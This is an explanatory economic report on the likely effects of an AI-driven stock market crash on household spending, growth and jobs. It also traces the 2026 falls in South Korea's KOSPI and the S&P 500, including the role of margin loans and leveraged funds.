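yearly cut in spending = value of the shares × percentage fall × households' share of the loss × cut per dollar lost

AFP puts the combined value of the five largest companies at $18 trillion. If their shares halved, investors would lose $9 trillion. If American households bore 60% of that loss and spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $162 billion a year.

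Published estimates give almost the same answer. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that a large crash would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors over $15 trillion, according to Finviz's *Gita Gopinath warns of $15 trillion global loss amid record foreign exposure*. On these figures, households would bear about 57% of the combined loss. The table uses this share and the 3.2 cents from Chodorow-Reich and colleagues. It assumes American GDP of $32 trillion and an S&P 500 worth $61 trillion, as in June.

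| Fall in share prices | Value lost | Loss to US households | Yearly cut in spending | Cut as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest companies, 50% | $9.0tn | $5.1tn | $164bn | 0.5% |
| Whole S&P 500, 20% | $12.2tn | $7.0tn | $223bn | 0.7% |
| Whole S&P 500, 50% | $30.5tn | $17.4tn | $556bn | 1.7% |

If the crash were limited to the five companies, the loss of spending would slow the economy but probably not cause a recession, since the IMF expected American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. If the whole market halved, the drop in household spending alone would take away most of a year's growth.

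The Economist reached a similar result using a different method in *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark a global recession*. It calculated that a fall like the dot-com bust would reduce households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP. American households were worth about $175 trillion in mid-2025, so they would lose around $14 trillion and cut spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost.

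These are direct effects. When a restaurant loses customers and dismisses a waiter, the waiter also spends less. But some of the lost spending would have gone to imports, and that part of the loss hurts foreign producers instead of American ones.

### What AI spending adds to growth

A crash would also make it harder for companies to pay for data centres. If they cut that spending, GDP would fall by less than the cut, because some of the equipment is imported and GDP counts only what a country produces. For example, if a company installs a $100 server and $80 of it came from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports by $80, and GDP by $20.

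Some striking claims about growth in 2025 left out this subtraction. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of the year. His figure was correct for investment, but much of the equipment came from Asia. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, allowed for imports and put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

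The contribution in 2026 was probably larger, because spending grew so quickly. It can be estimated roughly as

contribution to growth = yearly increase in spending × share produced at home / GDP

The four hyperscalers spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, an increase of $384 billion at a yearly rate, or 1.2% of GDP. If half of that increase went on imports and foreign sites, which is a guess, AI spending was adding about 0.6 percentage points to American growth, around a quarter of the growth the IMF expected for the year. Part of the increase also came from higher component prices, which raise spending but not output.

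AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so its contribution ends when spending levels off, even at a very high level. If the hyperscalers then cut their $730 billion of yearly spending by half, American production would fall by about $183 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, under the same assumptions. AI spending, which had been adding 0.6 points to growth, would then reduce it by the same amount.

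The Economist thought the effect of a crash on consumers would "dwarf" the effect of lost AI investment, because so many of the chips are imported. That is consistent with the figures for 2026, which imply a loss of 1.7% of GDP through consumers if the stock market halves and 0.6% through investment if hyperscaler spending halves. But the gap may not last. According to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year. If half of that is produced at home, a complete halt in spending would reduce GDP by about 1.8%, about as much as the consumer effect of a halved stock market.

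The countries that make the imported equipment would bear the rest of the cut. 凤凰网 reports that South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for over three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. The exporters therefore have few other customers.

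### Jobs, taxes and foreign shareholders

The estimated 0.7% drop in hours worked after a 20% fall in share prices would equal about 1.1 million American jobs if employers dismissed people instead of shortening their hours. If the effect grew in proportion, a 50% fall would eliminate about 2.8 million jobs. Many of these would be in restaurants, shops and other local services, where workers often own few shares or none.

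Governments would collect less tax just as more people needed help. When share prices fall, investors have less profit to declare, and technology employees earn less from the shares they receive as pay. Federal capital gains tax revenue fell from about $127 billion in 2000 to about $49 billion in 2002.

Foreigners owned about $18 trillion of American shares, by The Economist's count, so they would lose about $9 trillion if prices halved. They would also sell less to American consumers, whose spending makes up almost 20% of the world's GDP (Wattret (2025)). The $556 billion spending cut shown in the table is about 2.6% of that spending, so it would directly reduce global demand by about 0.5%.

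### Gopinath's $35 trillion

Gopinath's estimate comes from an October 2025 essay in The Economist. Ara's reprint, *What if the AI bubble bursts*, puts American households' loss at over $20 trillion, roughly 70% of GDP in 2024. Adding the foreign loss of over $15 trillion gives the total of $35 trillion.

The estimate applies a crash the size of the dot-com bust to the much larger shareholdings of 2025. Spoken Goods' *The Indicator from Planet Money* (2025), a summary of a podcast about the essay, describes the modeled crash as a fall of 50% to 60% over two years. The estimate therefore measures what such a crash would cost, not how likely one is.

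The size of the dot-com bust depends on how one measures it. Econbrowser's *What If?* puts household holdings of shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025 and considers a 26% drop, based on how far such holdings fell after 2000. That would cost households about $13 trillion, close to the $14 trillion implied by The Economist's calculation. Gopinath's $20 trillion is about 40% of the same holdings. Part of the difference probably arises because an index can be compared on its highest and lowest days, while household figures are quarterly and include new purchases.

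Gopinath's estimate of a $15 trillion loss for foreigners looks high, because it would require an 83% fall in the $18 trillion of American shares they own. Even a 60% fall would cost them about $11 trillion. Her estimate may also include losses on other assets or from a weaker dollar. These figures suggest a worldwide loss of between $22 trillion and $31 trillion on American shares alone.

The estimated effect on spending is easier to support because two quite different methods give fairly similar results. avebarna's *anais do capitalismo mais que tardio 31* (2025), a blog that quotes the essay, reports that consumption growth could fall by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by two, before any decline in investment. If households cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $640 billion, or 2.2% of 2024 GDP.

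By May 2026 Gopinath had raised her estimate of the likely damage to about 2.5% of American GDP, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). "We're talking about a recession just purely coming from a wealth shock," she said. With normal growth a little above 2%, a loss of that size would shrink the economy slightly, so on these numbers the recession would be mild.

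### Official scenarios for an AI crash

International organisations have modelled an AI crash several times. The IMF's first scenario, from October 2025, combined a moderate fall in AI shares with tighter credit and reduced global growth by 0.4%, according to its *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). The IMF added that the losses could be greater, especially in the United States and Asia, if share prices fell further, technology investment dropped sharply and AI raised productivity less than expected.

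A year later it modelled something closer to that. In the harshest of three scenarios, AI or its profits disappoint, investors lose confidence and share prices plunge. American investment and Asian exports fall, and the dollar weakens. 凤凰网, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says this would take up to 1.3 percentage points off global growth in 2028. Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) reports that global GDP in 2028 would be 1.1% below its expected level. The two figures are not quite consistent, but both put the loss at a little over 1%.

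The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its own scenario on 4 December 2026, combining an AI crash with persistently expensive energy. Together they would take 0.7 percentage points off global growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). The AI crash alone would do less damage. The OECD's main forecast does not include the crash and has the world economy growing 3.3% in both years, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026).

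A few days later, Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao described a private scenario to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. It has the clearest figures for what happens to share prices and data centres.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | Global growth 0.4% lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | Plunging share prices, lower US investment, weaker Asian exports and dollar | Up to 1.3 points off global growth in 2028 |
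| OECD, December 2026 | Expensive energy, falling share prices worldwide, investors demanding more for taking risks | 0.7 points off global growth in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares down 20%, much more uncertainty, costlier corporate borrowing, a pause in data-centre investment | Global GDP 1.3% lower in the first year, US growth close to zero |

The IMF's estimate roughly tripled in a year, but its assumptions became much harsher, so the increase does not measure how much the danger grew. The IMF stressed that none of its three scenarios was a forecast and did not say which was most likely. In the other two, AI either raises productivity without much inflation or grows so fast that chipmakers and builders cannot keep up.

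Bloomberg's result is surprisingly large for a 20% fall in share prices. The wealth effect of such a fall is only about 0.7% of American GDP, so much of the loss must come from the pause in construction, the uncertainty and more expensive credit. Galvao warned that the losses could be even greater if the crash disrupted the banks. None of these scenarios is nearly as severe as the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2008 the IMF expected the world economy to grow 3.8% in 2009, but it shrank slightly, so growth was about four percentage points below the forecast.

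### Records in dollars, output and jobs

AFP warned of record damage but did not specify a unit. The table compares this century's two large crashes using approximate figures for the value of American shares.

| | 2000–02 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Value lost on American shares | $7–8tn | about $11tn |
| Loss as a share of yearly GDP | about 75% | about 75% |
| Fall in GDP in the recession | under 0.5% | about 4% |
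| Jobs lost | 2.7 million | 8.7 million |
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10.0% |

A 20% fall in the S&P 500 from its June level would erase about $12 trillion, a record in dollars. If the five largest companies lost half their value and every other share held steady, the loss would be $9 trillion, less than the losses of 2007 to 2009. The dollar loss is a poor measure of the harm. In 2022 the S&P 500 lost about $10 trillion of value, but the United States had no recession.

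Losses are more fairly compared as a share of GDP. In both crashes, shares lost about three-quarters of a year's GDP, as they did in the crash that began in 1929. Shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost about $74 billion by the summer of 1932, roughly 70% of GDP in 1929. A loss of 75% of GDP in 2026 would be $24 trillion, which would take a fall of about 40% in the S&P 500. This is a smaller percentage fall than in any of the three earlier crashes, and it would be enough because the market was so large relative to the economy in June. A fall as steep as the one that began in 2000 would therefore set a record as a share of GDP.

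A record for lost output or jobs is much less likely. In the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter and about one worker in four was unemployed. If the S&P 500 halved and all spending on data centres stopped, the direct loss, by the earlier estimates, would be about 1.7% of GDP from lower consumer spending and 1.8% from lower investment. Together that is 3.5%. With normal growth of a little over 2%, GDP would fall by 1% to 1.5% if the whole loss came in one year. Even this extreme case would be milder than the 2007 to 2009 recession, unless failing lenders or frightened employers made it much worse.

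### Similar losses and different recessions

Relative to GDP, shareholders lost about the same amount in 2000–02 as in 2007–09, but the second crash led to more than three times as many job losses. Housing and debt accounted for most of the difference.

Few households borrow to buy shares, but most borrow to buy a home. A family that puts $30,000 of its own money into a $300,000 house owes the other $270,000. If the price drops 20%, to $240,000, the family has lost its $30,000 and owes $30,000 more than the house is worth. A family with $30,000 of shares and no loan would lose $6,000 if the shares fell 20%.

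Housing wealth is also spread more evenly than stock wealth, and people with large mortgages and few other savings have to cut their spending when they lose it. The economists Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi estimated in 2013 that households spent 5 to 7 cents less for each dollar of housing wealth they lost. That is about twice the effect of losing a dollar of stock wealth.

Banks had lent much of the money, so their losses also hurt borrowers who had done nothing unusual. Healthy companies found it harder to get loans and laid off staff. After 2000, by contrast, most banks remained sound, the Fed was able to encourage borrowing, and a growing housing market offset some of the weakness in technology.

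Axios reports that Gopinath draws the same distinction. In her view, the debt before 2008 built up in households and banks, while the risks in 2026 lay more in government debt and expensive technology shares. That makes 2000 a better comparison for an AI crash than 2008, as long as losses at private-credit funds and insurers do not spread to the banks. A crash could therefore set a record for lost wealth and still cause an ordinary recession.

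### The giants of the dot-com bust

AFP's statement that the dot-com bust "mostly wiped out smaller companies" is largely true of bankruptcies. Hundreds of young internet companies closed, while the biggest technology companies survived. But some large companies also went bankrupt, such as the telephone company WorldCom, once worth well over $100 billion.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, and its shares then fell almost 90%. Intel and Oracle each fell by more than 80%, and Microsoft by about 65%. The four companies together lost roughly $1.5 trillion in market value, about a fifth of the loss on all American shares.

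A company's survival does not help shareholders if its shares never recover in their lifetime. Cisco was profitable for most of the 25 years after its 2000 peak, but its share price did not pass that peak until December 2025. Goldstein was right that a blow to the largest companies would be felt widely, but that would not be new. The five largest companies make up more of the index than the leaders did in 2000, so the same percentage fall in their shares would hurt index funds more.

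### What could soften a crash

The Federal Reserve can lower interest rates, which reduces mortgage and loan payments and raises the present value of companies' future earnings. In 2001 it cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. The wealth effect builds over about two years, so lower rates have time to work before most of the spending disappears. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' estimate for jobs and pay applies only if the central bank does not cut rates in response.

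Inflation could delay such cuts. The OECD forecasts inflation of 3.9% in 2026 and 3.7% in 2027 for the G20 group of large economies, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). According to another headline on Yicai's site, the OECD expected the Fed to raise rates in December and again early in 2027. That would probably change in a serious crash, because lower spending reduces inflation. The European Central Bank raised rates in July 2008 but was cutting them by October. The danger is greater if energy keeps prices high while spending falls, which is why the OECD put the two shocks in the same scenario.

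Governments can also support spending, in part automatically, since people who lose income pay less tax and may receive unemployment benefits. Further help is harder to afford than in 2001, when the federal government had just run a budget surplus and its debt was about 55% of GDP. Spoken Goods puts American public debt at around 120% of GDP in late 2025 and notes that borrowing had become expensive. In October 2026, the IMF warned that large debts and deficits might leave many countries unable to keep protecting consumers if oil prices jumped again (金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026)).

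A government with high debt can still borrow in an emergency if investors want its bonds. In 2008 they rushed to buy American government bonds even though the crisis had started in the United States, which lowered the government's borrowing costs. They might do so again, but in the IMF's harshest AI scenario the dollar weakens, which suggests that foreign investors would be less eager to put money into the country. Kurtenbach reports that Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, named rising bond yields as a separate risk from an AI correction.

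Many households had been drawing on their savings to keep spending, the OECD found, and protection against another shock was "wearing thin", according to Xinhua. Someone who saved little because their shares kept rising may have to cut spending after a crash both because they are poorer and to rebuild their savings. In that case, the estimate of 3.2 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth would be too low.

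## What happened to South Korean and American shares after June

The June warnings were mostly about American shares, but the crash came in South Korea. The KOSPI lost almost half its value between late June and late November, while the S&P 500 never closed more than about 12% below its record. South Korea's crash is therefore a partial test of what happens when AI shares collapse.

### The KOSPI's rise and two falls

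The economics blog Noahpinion dates the steepest part of the rise to around March, when the KOSPI was near 5,000. By late June it was above 9,000. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up more than half of the index. Their shares had good reason to rise, because AI data centres need enormous amounts of memory, much of which these two companies make, and SK hynix's operating profit more than tripled in a year.

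Small investors bought in late, putting about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). Kim Han-kyung, a Seoul resident who first bought Korean shares in early May, told Lee and Cha, "I got completely swept up in the frenzy."

The table starts from 22 June, close to the top of the market. The levels marked "about" are estimates from reported percentage changes.

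| Date | KOSPI close | Change since 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,115 | – |
| 30 June | about 8,460 | −7% |
| 27 July | 6,756 | −26% |
| 30 July | about 5,590 | −39% |
| 31 July | 6,595 | −28% |
| 23 September | 7,081 | −22% |
| 23 October | 5,550 | −39% |
| 25 November | about 4,690 | −49% |
| 4 December | 5,242 | −42% |

The KOSPI had already lost a fifth of its value in July when ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, began trading in Shanghai on 27 July. *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index swung widely that day but closed almost 1% higher. *South Korea's AI bubble bursts, stock market plunges with US$2T lost* (Dunne) reports that CXMT's shares rose more than 460%, and that SK hynix's profits grew strongly but fell short of investors' hopes. The KOSPI then dropped nearly 11% on 28 July and another 6% on 29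 July. It jumped 18% on 31 July but still lost 22% over the month, its worst since the global financial crisis.

Reports put the fall at either almost 40% or 44%. The lower figure is right for July's closing prices, which fell about 39% from 22 June. The 44% comes from a social media post that Dunne quotes. Even the lowest point during trading on 29 July was about 42% below the 22 June close, so 44% would require measuring from a higher point during trading in June.

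The KOSPI recovered to 7,080.92 by 23 September (Lee, 2026, *Investors turn cautious ahead of Chuseok, limiting KOSPI gains to 0.9%*), but a month later it had fallen back to 5,550.30 (EconoTimes, 2026, *South Korea’s KOSPI Recovers From Early 2.14% Decline to Close Higher*). It closed at 5,348.86 on 2 December (Park, 2026, *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs*), having gained about 14% in the five sessions to that day (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*). It must therefore have closed near 4,690 on 25 November, well below July's low.

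By December the index had fallen almost back to its March level of about 5,000. Many people who bought in May and June had lost at least a third of their money. Small investors sold a record amount during the rebound on 31 July. This looked like panic at the time, but the index was 20% lower by 4 December.

### How borrowing enlarged the fall

Many Koreans had bought shares with a broker's loan, called a margin loan, using the shares as security.

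Suppose an investor has 10 million won, borrows another 10 million, and buys shares for 20 million. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, or 14 million won. If they fall below that and the investor has no cash to add, the broker sells enough of them, and uses the money to repay part of the loan, to restore the 140%:

forced sale = (1.4 × loan − value of the shares) / 0.4

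| Fall in the share price | Value of the shares | Investor's money left | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18m won | 8m won | none |
| 30% | 14m won | 4m won | none |
| 35% | 13m won | 3m won | 2.5m won |
| 40% | 12m won | 2m won | 5m won |

Brokers sell nothing until the price has fallen 30%, and then their sales grow quickly. Each broker's sales push the price down a little more, which brings other borrowers to their own limits. An investor who bought the whole index on these terms on 22 June would have reached the limit on 28 July, the day the KOSPI fell nearly 11%.

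Leveraged funds had to sell as well. Since late May, Koreans had been able to buy funds that double the daily moves of a single company's shares. After an 11% fall, such a fund has to cut its holdings by an amount equal to 22% of its investors' money. Noahpinion notes that leveraged funds usually hold derivatives, contracts whose value follows the share price, instead of shares. The selling can still reach the stock market because the banks that supply the contracts trade the shares to protect themselves.

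These funds also have to buy after a rise, which may help explain the 18% rebound on 31 July. Swings of this size hurt the funds' investors even when prices end up almost where they started. The KOSPI fell only 2% between 27 and 31 July, but a fund that doubled the index's daily moves would have lost about 9%.

Dunne reports a record 38.6 trillion won of margin loans. Forced sales need buyers on the day, so daily trading is a more useful comparison than total market value. Investors traded shares worth 25.1 trillion won on 4 December, and selling everything behind the loans would have taken more than a day and a half at that pace. The loans equalled about 0.5% of the value of all KOSPI shares at their June level. The total excludes borrowing elsewhere, such as a loan of 50 million won secured on an apartment that Lee Jung-min, a 40-year-old trader, described to Lee and Cha.

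Borrowing explains why shares fell so fast better than it explains why they started falling. Noahpinion says the fall may have begun because traders started to doubt that memory-chip profits would keep growing, or because the country ran out of people willing to borrow more. Angel Zhong, a finance professor quoted in RMIT's *South Korea's AI sell-off shows how quickly market optimism can turn*, points out that borrowing had also enlarged the earlier gains, so part of the value investors lost in July existed only because other people had borrowed to buy shares.

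### The report of 360,000 forced sales

Dunne writes that brokers automatically sold the shares of about 360,000 people who had borrowed to invest. Dunne gives no source for the number, and Lee and Cha do not mention it in their Bloomberg account of the same crash.

The social media post in Dunne's article claims that over 3% of the population, or more than 1.5 million people, lost their whole trading accounts. That is much harder to believe than the figure of 360,000 people facing forced sales, which is unconfirmed but plausible given the size of the loans. Few people without loans or leveraged funds lose everything in a fall of about 40%, so it would be odd if four times as many people had lost everything as had faced a forced sale.

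### The government's response

Many small investors blamed the government. President Lee Jae Myung had promoted stock-market reform, and the authorities had allowed the single-company leveraged funds partly to stop Koreans from buying similar products abroad. In mid-July the authorities temporarily stopped new funds of this type from listing. Late that month they promised further measures to calm the market and limit small investors' access to such funds.

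The listing halt could not have prevented the forced selling two weeks later, because the existing funds still had to follow their formula. Limiting new money into the funds in May would have done more, but it would have been unpopular while prices were rising.

In the autumn, investors hoped the authorities would activate an expanded stabilisation fund of 20 trillion won (Lee (2026), in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). The fund was smaller than the value of shares traded on 4 December alone, so it could not have stopped heavy selling for long. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities thought that hopes for the fund and a sense that shares had fallen too far had helped to support prices, but that the effect was fading by 3 December. Foreign investors did much of the buying in the rebound, while small Korean investors sold.

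### The Korean economy after the crash

Lee and Cha put the value of South Korea's stock market at $3.9 trillion at the end of July. On that basis, shareholders lost about 3,800 trillion won between 22 June and 25 November, or around 1.4 times the country's yearly GDP of roughly 2,700 trillion won. Relative to GDP, that is almost twice the loss in the largest American crashes.

South Korea's shareholders lost heavily in the July crash, but the country's exports did not suffer. They reached a record $121.6 billion in November, 100.2% more than a year earlier, because foreign customers kept buying memory chips. The hyperscalers had raised their spending plans in the same month as the crash.

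The won also held up, strengthening from about 1,530 to the dollar on 23 June to 1,322.7 on 4 December. Booming exports probably helped, since exporters exchange some of the dollars they earn for won. Foreigners who leave a stock market often sell the currency too, which weakens it and makes imports and foreign debts more expensive. Because the won strengthened, an American who held the index from 22 June to 4 December lost about a third in dollars, compared with 42% in won.

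The effect on household spending is much less clear. If Korean households owned a third of the shares, which is a guess, and cut their spending by the 3.2 cents for each dollar lost that is estimated for Americans, the loss since June would reduce yearly spending by about 1.5% of GDP. But most of that wealth had existed for only a few months, so many families had probably not begun to spend it. People who bought late with borrowed money were the most likely to cut back, because they had lost savings rather than recent gains, and some still had debts to repay.

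Dunne, like Lee and Cha, describes angry and ruined investors but no failing banks or brokers. This is weak evidence that loans secured on homes are sound, because they can take months to go bad. There is good reason to expect few losses on margin loans. In the example above, a 40% fall costs the borrower 80% of their money, but the shares still cover the loan. Forced sales also protected the lenders, although they made the crash worse for shareholders.

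### American shares from July to December

American technology shares also weakened in July. The Magnificent Seven, which include the five largest companies, fell 11% from a record in late May and lost $2 trillion in value, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Noahpinion. The wider market recovered, and for a time oil affected it more than AI did. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026) attributed a rebound in the second week of September to lower oil prices. The S&P 500 reached its record on 6 October, about 6% above its level on the day of AFP's warning.

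| Date | S&P 500 close | Change since the record |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | about 7,370 | – |
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – |
| 16 October | about 7,660 | −2.0% |
| 30 October | 7,580.07 | −3.1% |
| 6 November | 7,376.86 | −5.7% |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | −3.3% |
| 20 November | about 6,910 | −11.6% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | −6.7% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −6.7% |

The October losses were small. The first severe day was 5 November, when the index fell 4.36% after the Democrats won the midterm elections (Ehsan, *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*, 2026). Investors feared tougher regulation of AI. An index of chip shares fell 12% that week, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has fewer technology companies, lost less than 1%.

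The market had recovered much of that loss by 13 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026), but it then had its worst week in more than 18 months. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and entered a correction, and the Nasdaq lost the last of its gains for the year (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026). The reported causes included higher borrowing costs, worries that companies would build data centres more slowly, and Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). Anthropic's shares fell about 9% on their second day of trading.

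Borrowing had become harder for weaker companies. SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale, five months after investors had placed orders for $89 billion of its first bonds. The analyst Luke Lango took this as a sign that lenders were turning away from the riskier AI companies.

The fall also had a small effect on households' finances. In the University of Michigan's November survey, people with the largest shareholdings reported that their personal finances had worsened, though this doesn't show that they spent less. The survey ended on 16 November, before most of that week's losses, so it may understate how much worse off they felt by the 20th.

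The S&P 500 rebounded 5.6% the next week, its best week since April 2025, according to Salina Post's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). By then, Huang was back at Nvidia and bargain hunters were buying. The index was still on course for its worst November since 2008 (The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026)).

Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade said, as reassurance, that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets (falls of 20% or more). But one in three is a substantial risk, and many of those corrections had nothing to do with an investment boom.

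The five largest companies' shares performed differently between late June and the end of October. Judging by their weights in the index, Microsoft gained about 40% and Apple about 20%, Nvidia and Amazon rose only slightly, and Alphabet lost about 20%. As a group the five gained around 8%, more than the index.

By 4 December the S&P 500 was about 1% below its level on 26 June. An investor who heeded the warnings and sold an S&P 500 fund that day would have missed a 6% gain and then avoided a slightly larger loss. One who sold a KOSPI fund at the end of June would have avoided a 38% fall.

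### The same news in both markets

Shares in both markets fell on 4 December in reaction to a report that OpenAI's revenue was below its internal target. The KOSPI had been up almost 3% earlier in the day but closed down 5.01% at 5,241.55 (The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026)). In New York, the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and the Nasdaq fell 2.37% to 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

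Nvidia shares fell 7.81% after a report that the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. American investors also learned that employers had cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they had added. Weak hiring is bad for the economy, but it also made traders expect fewer interest-rate rises in 2027, which helps share prices.

Concentration accounts for part of the gap between the two markets. Samsung and SK hynix each fell a little over 6%. Together they made up at least half of the KOSPI, so their declines lowered the index by about 3.1 percentage points. Nvidia lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.6 percentage points, based on its October weight. An index with half its value in two companies is no more diversified than an equal investment in eight companies. The equivalent number for the S&P 500 in June was 47.

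But the rest of the Korean market fell too, by an average of almost 4%, with 757 shares down and 127 up. If Samsung and SK hynix had made up only a tenth of the KOSPI and every share had moved as it did, the index would still have lost about 4%. In New York, with an hour of trading left, more of the American index's shares had risen than fallen (Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026)). The larger difference was that American investors could move their money into many companies that did not depend on AI. South Korea had fewer, and even its nuclear-power and electrical-equipment makers had become bets on data centres.

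Ordinary margin loans explain less than they seem to. American investors owed their brokers about $1.2 trillion in late 2025, according to FINRA, the industry regulator. That was a little under 2% of the value of American shares, compared with 0.5% in South Korea, although the American figure includes some professional investors. The Korean loans were so dangerous probably because people had taken out many of them close to the peak to buy the same few shares. New leveraged funds tied to those shares also traded in the same direction as the market every day.

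American investors also used borrowed money. Noahpinion noted the growth of margin loans and leveraged funds in the United States, and in November the Bank of England saw hedge funds amplify the fall in shares by cutting their borrowing. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley thought so many short-term investors had reduced their borrowing that they might have to buy back in as prices rose. Unless investors borrow again during the rebound, fewer of them will be forced to sell in the next fall.

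### Memory chips and the limits of the comparison

Korean shares crashed while the companies' sales were still growing rapidly. Strong current earnings therefore do little to protect AI shares in either Seoul or New York, because investors can lower their expectations long before earnings fall.

This is especially likely in the memory business. One company's memory chips are much like another's, so prices soar in a shortage and collapse when new factories open. Suppose a memory maker earns $10 a share in a boom year but averages $4 over a full cycle. At $80, its shares look cheap at 8 times current earnings, but they cost 20 times average earnings. CXMT, a new competitor, raised $8.6 billion in a share sale, which gave investors a reason to think the shortage would end sooner.

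In early December, Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, compared the largest falls. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers chip companies listed in the United States, had lost about 34%, the KOSPI 40%, Samsung 45% and SK hynix 54%. The KOSPI figure probably starts from a later high, since the index fell 49% from its June level. American chip shares also crashed, but less severely, and they made up a much smaller part of the American market than chip shares did of the South Korean market.

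Most of the largest American companies are less exposed to such a cycle. Apple sells phones, Alphabet sells advertising, and Microsoft sells software that businesses pay for every year. Nvidia most resembles a memory maker because its sales depend on a few customers' building plans, but its chips are harder to replace than memory. For the S&P 500 to fall by almost half, investors would have to lose faith in many more kinds of business than they did in Seoul.

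If that did happen, the mild effect on South Korea's economy would be a poor guide to the damage. South Korea's exports held up because the hyperscalers, the main source of demand for its AI memory, kept spending. In an American crash the hyperscalers' own shares would fall, and their shareholders and lenders might force them to cut construction. Korean factories would then lose the orders that protected the country's economy in 2026. American households would also lose wealth that many had built over a decade or more and relied on for retirement, whereas much of the wealth Koreans lost had existed only since the spring.
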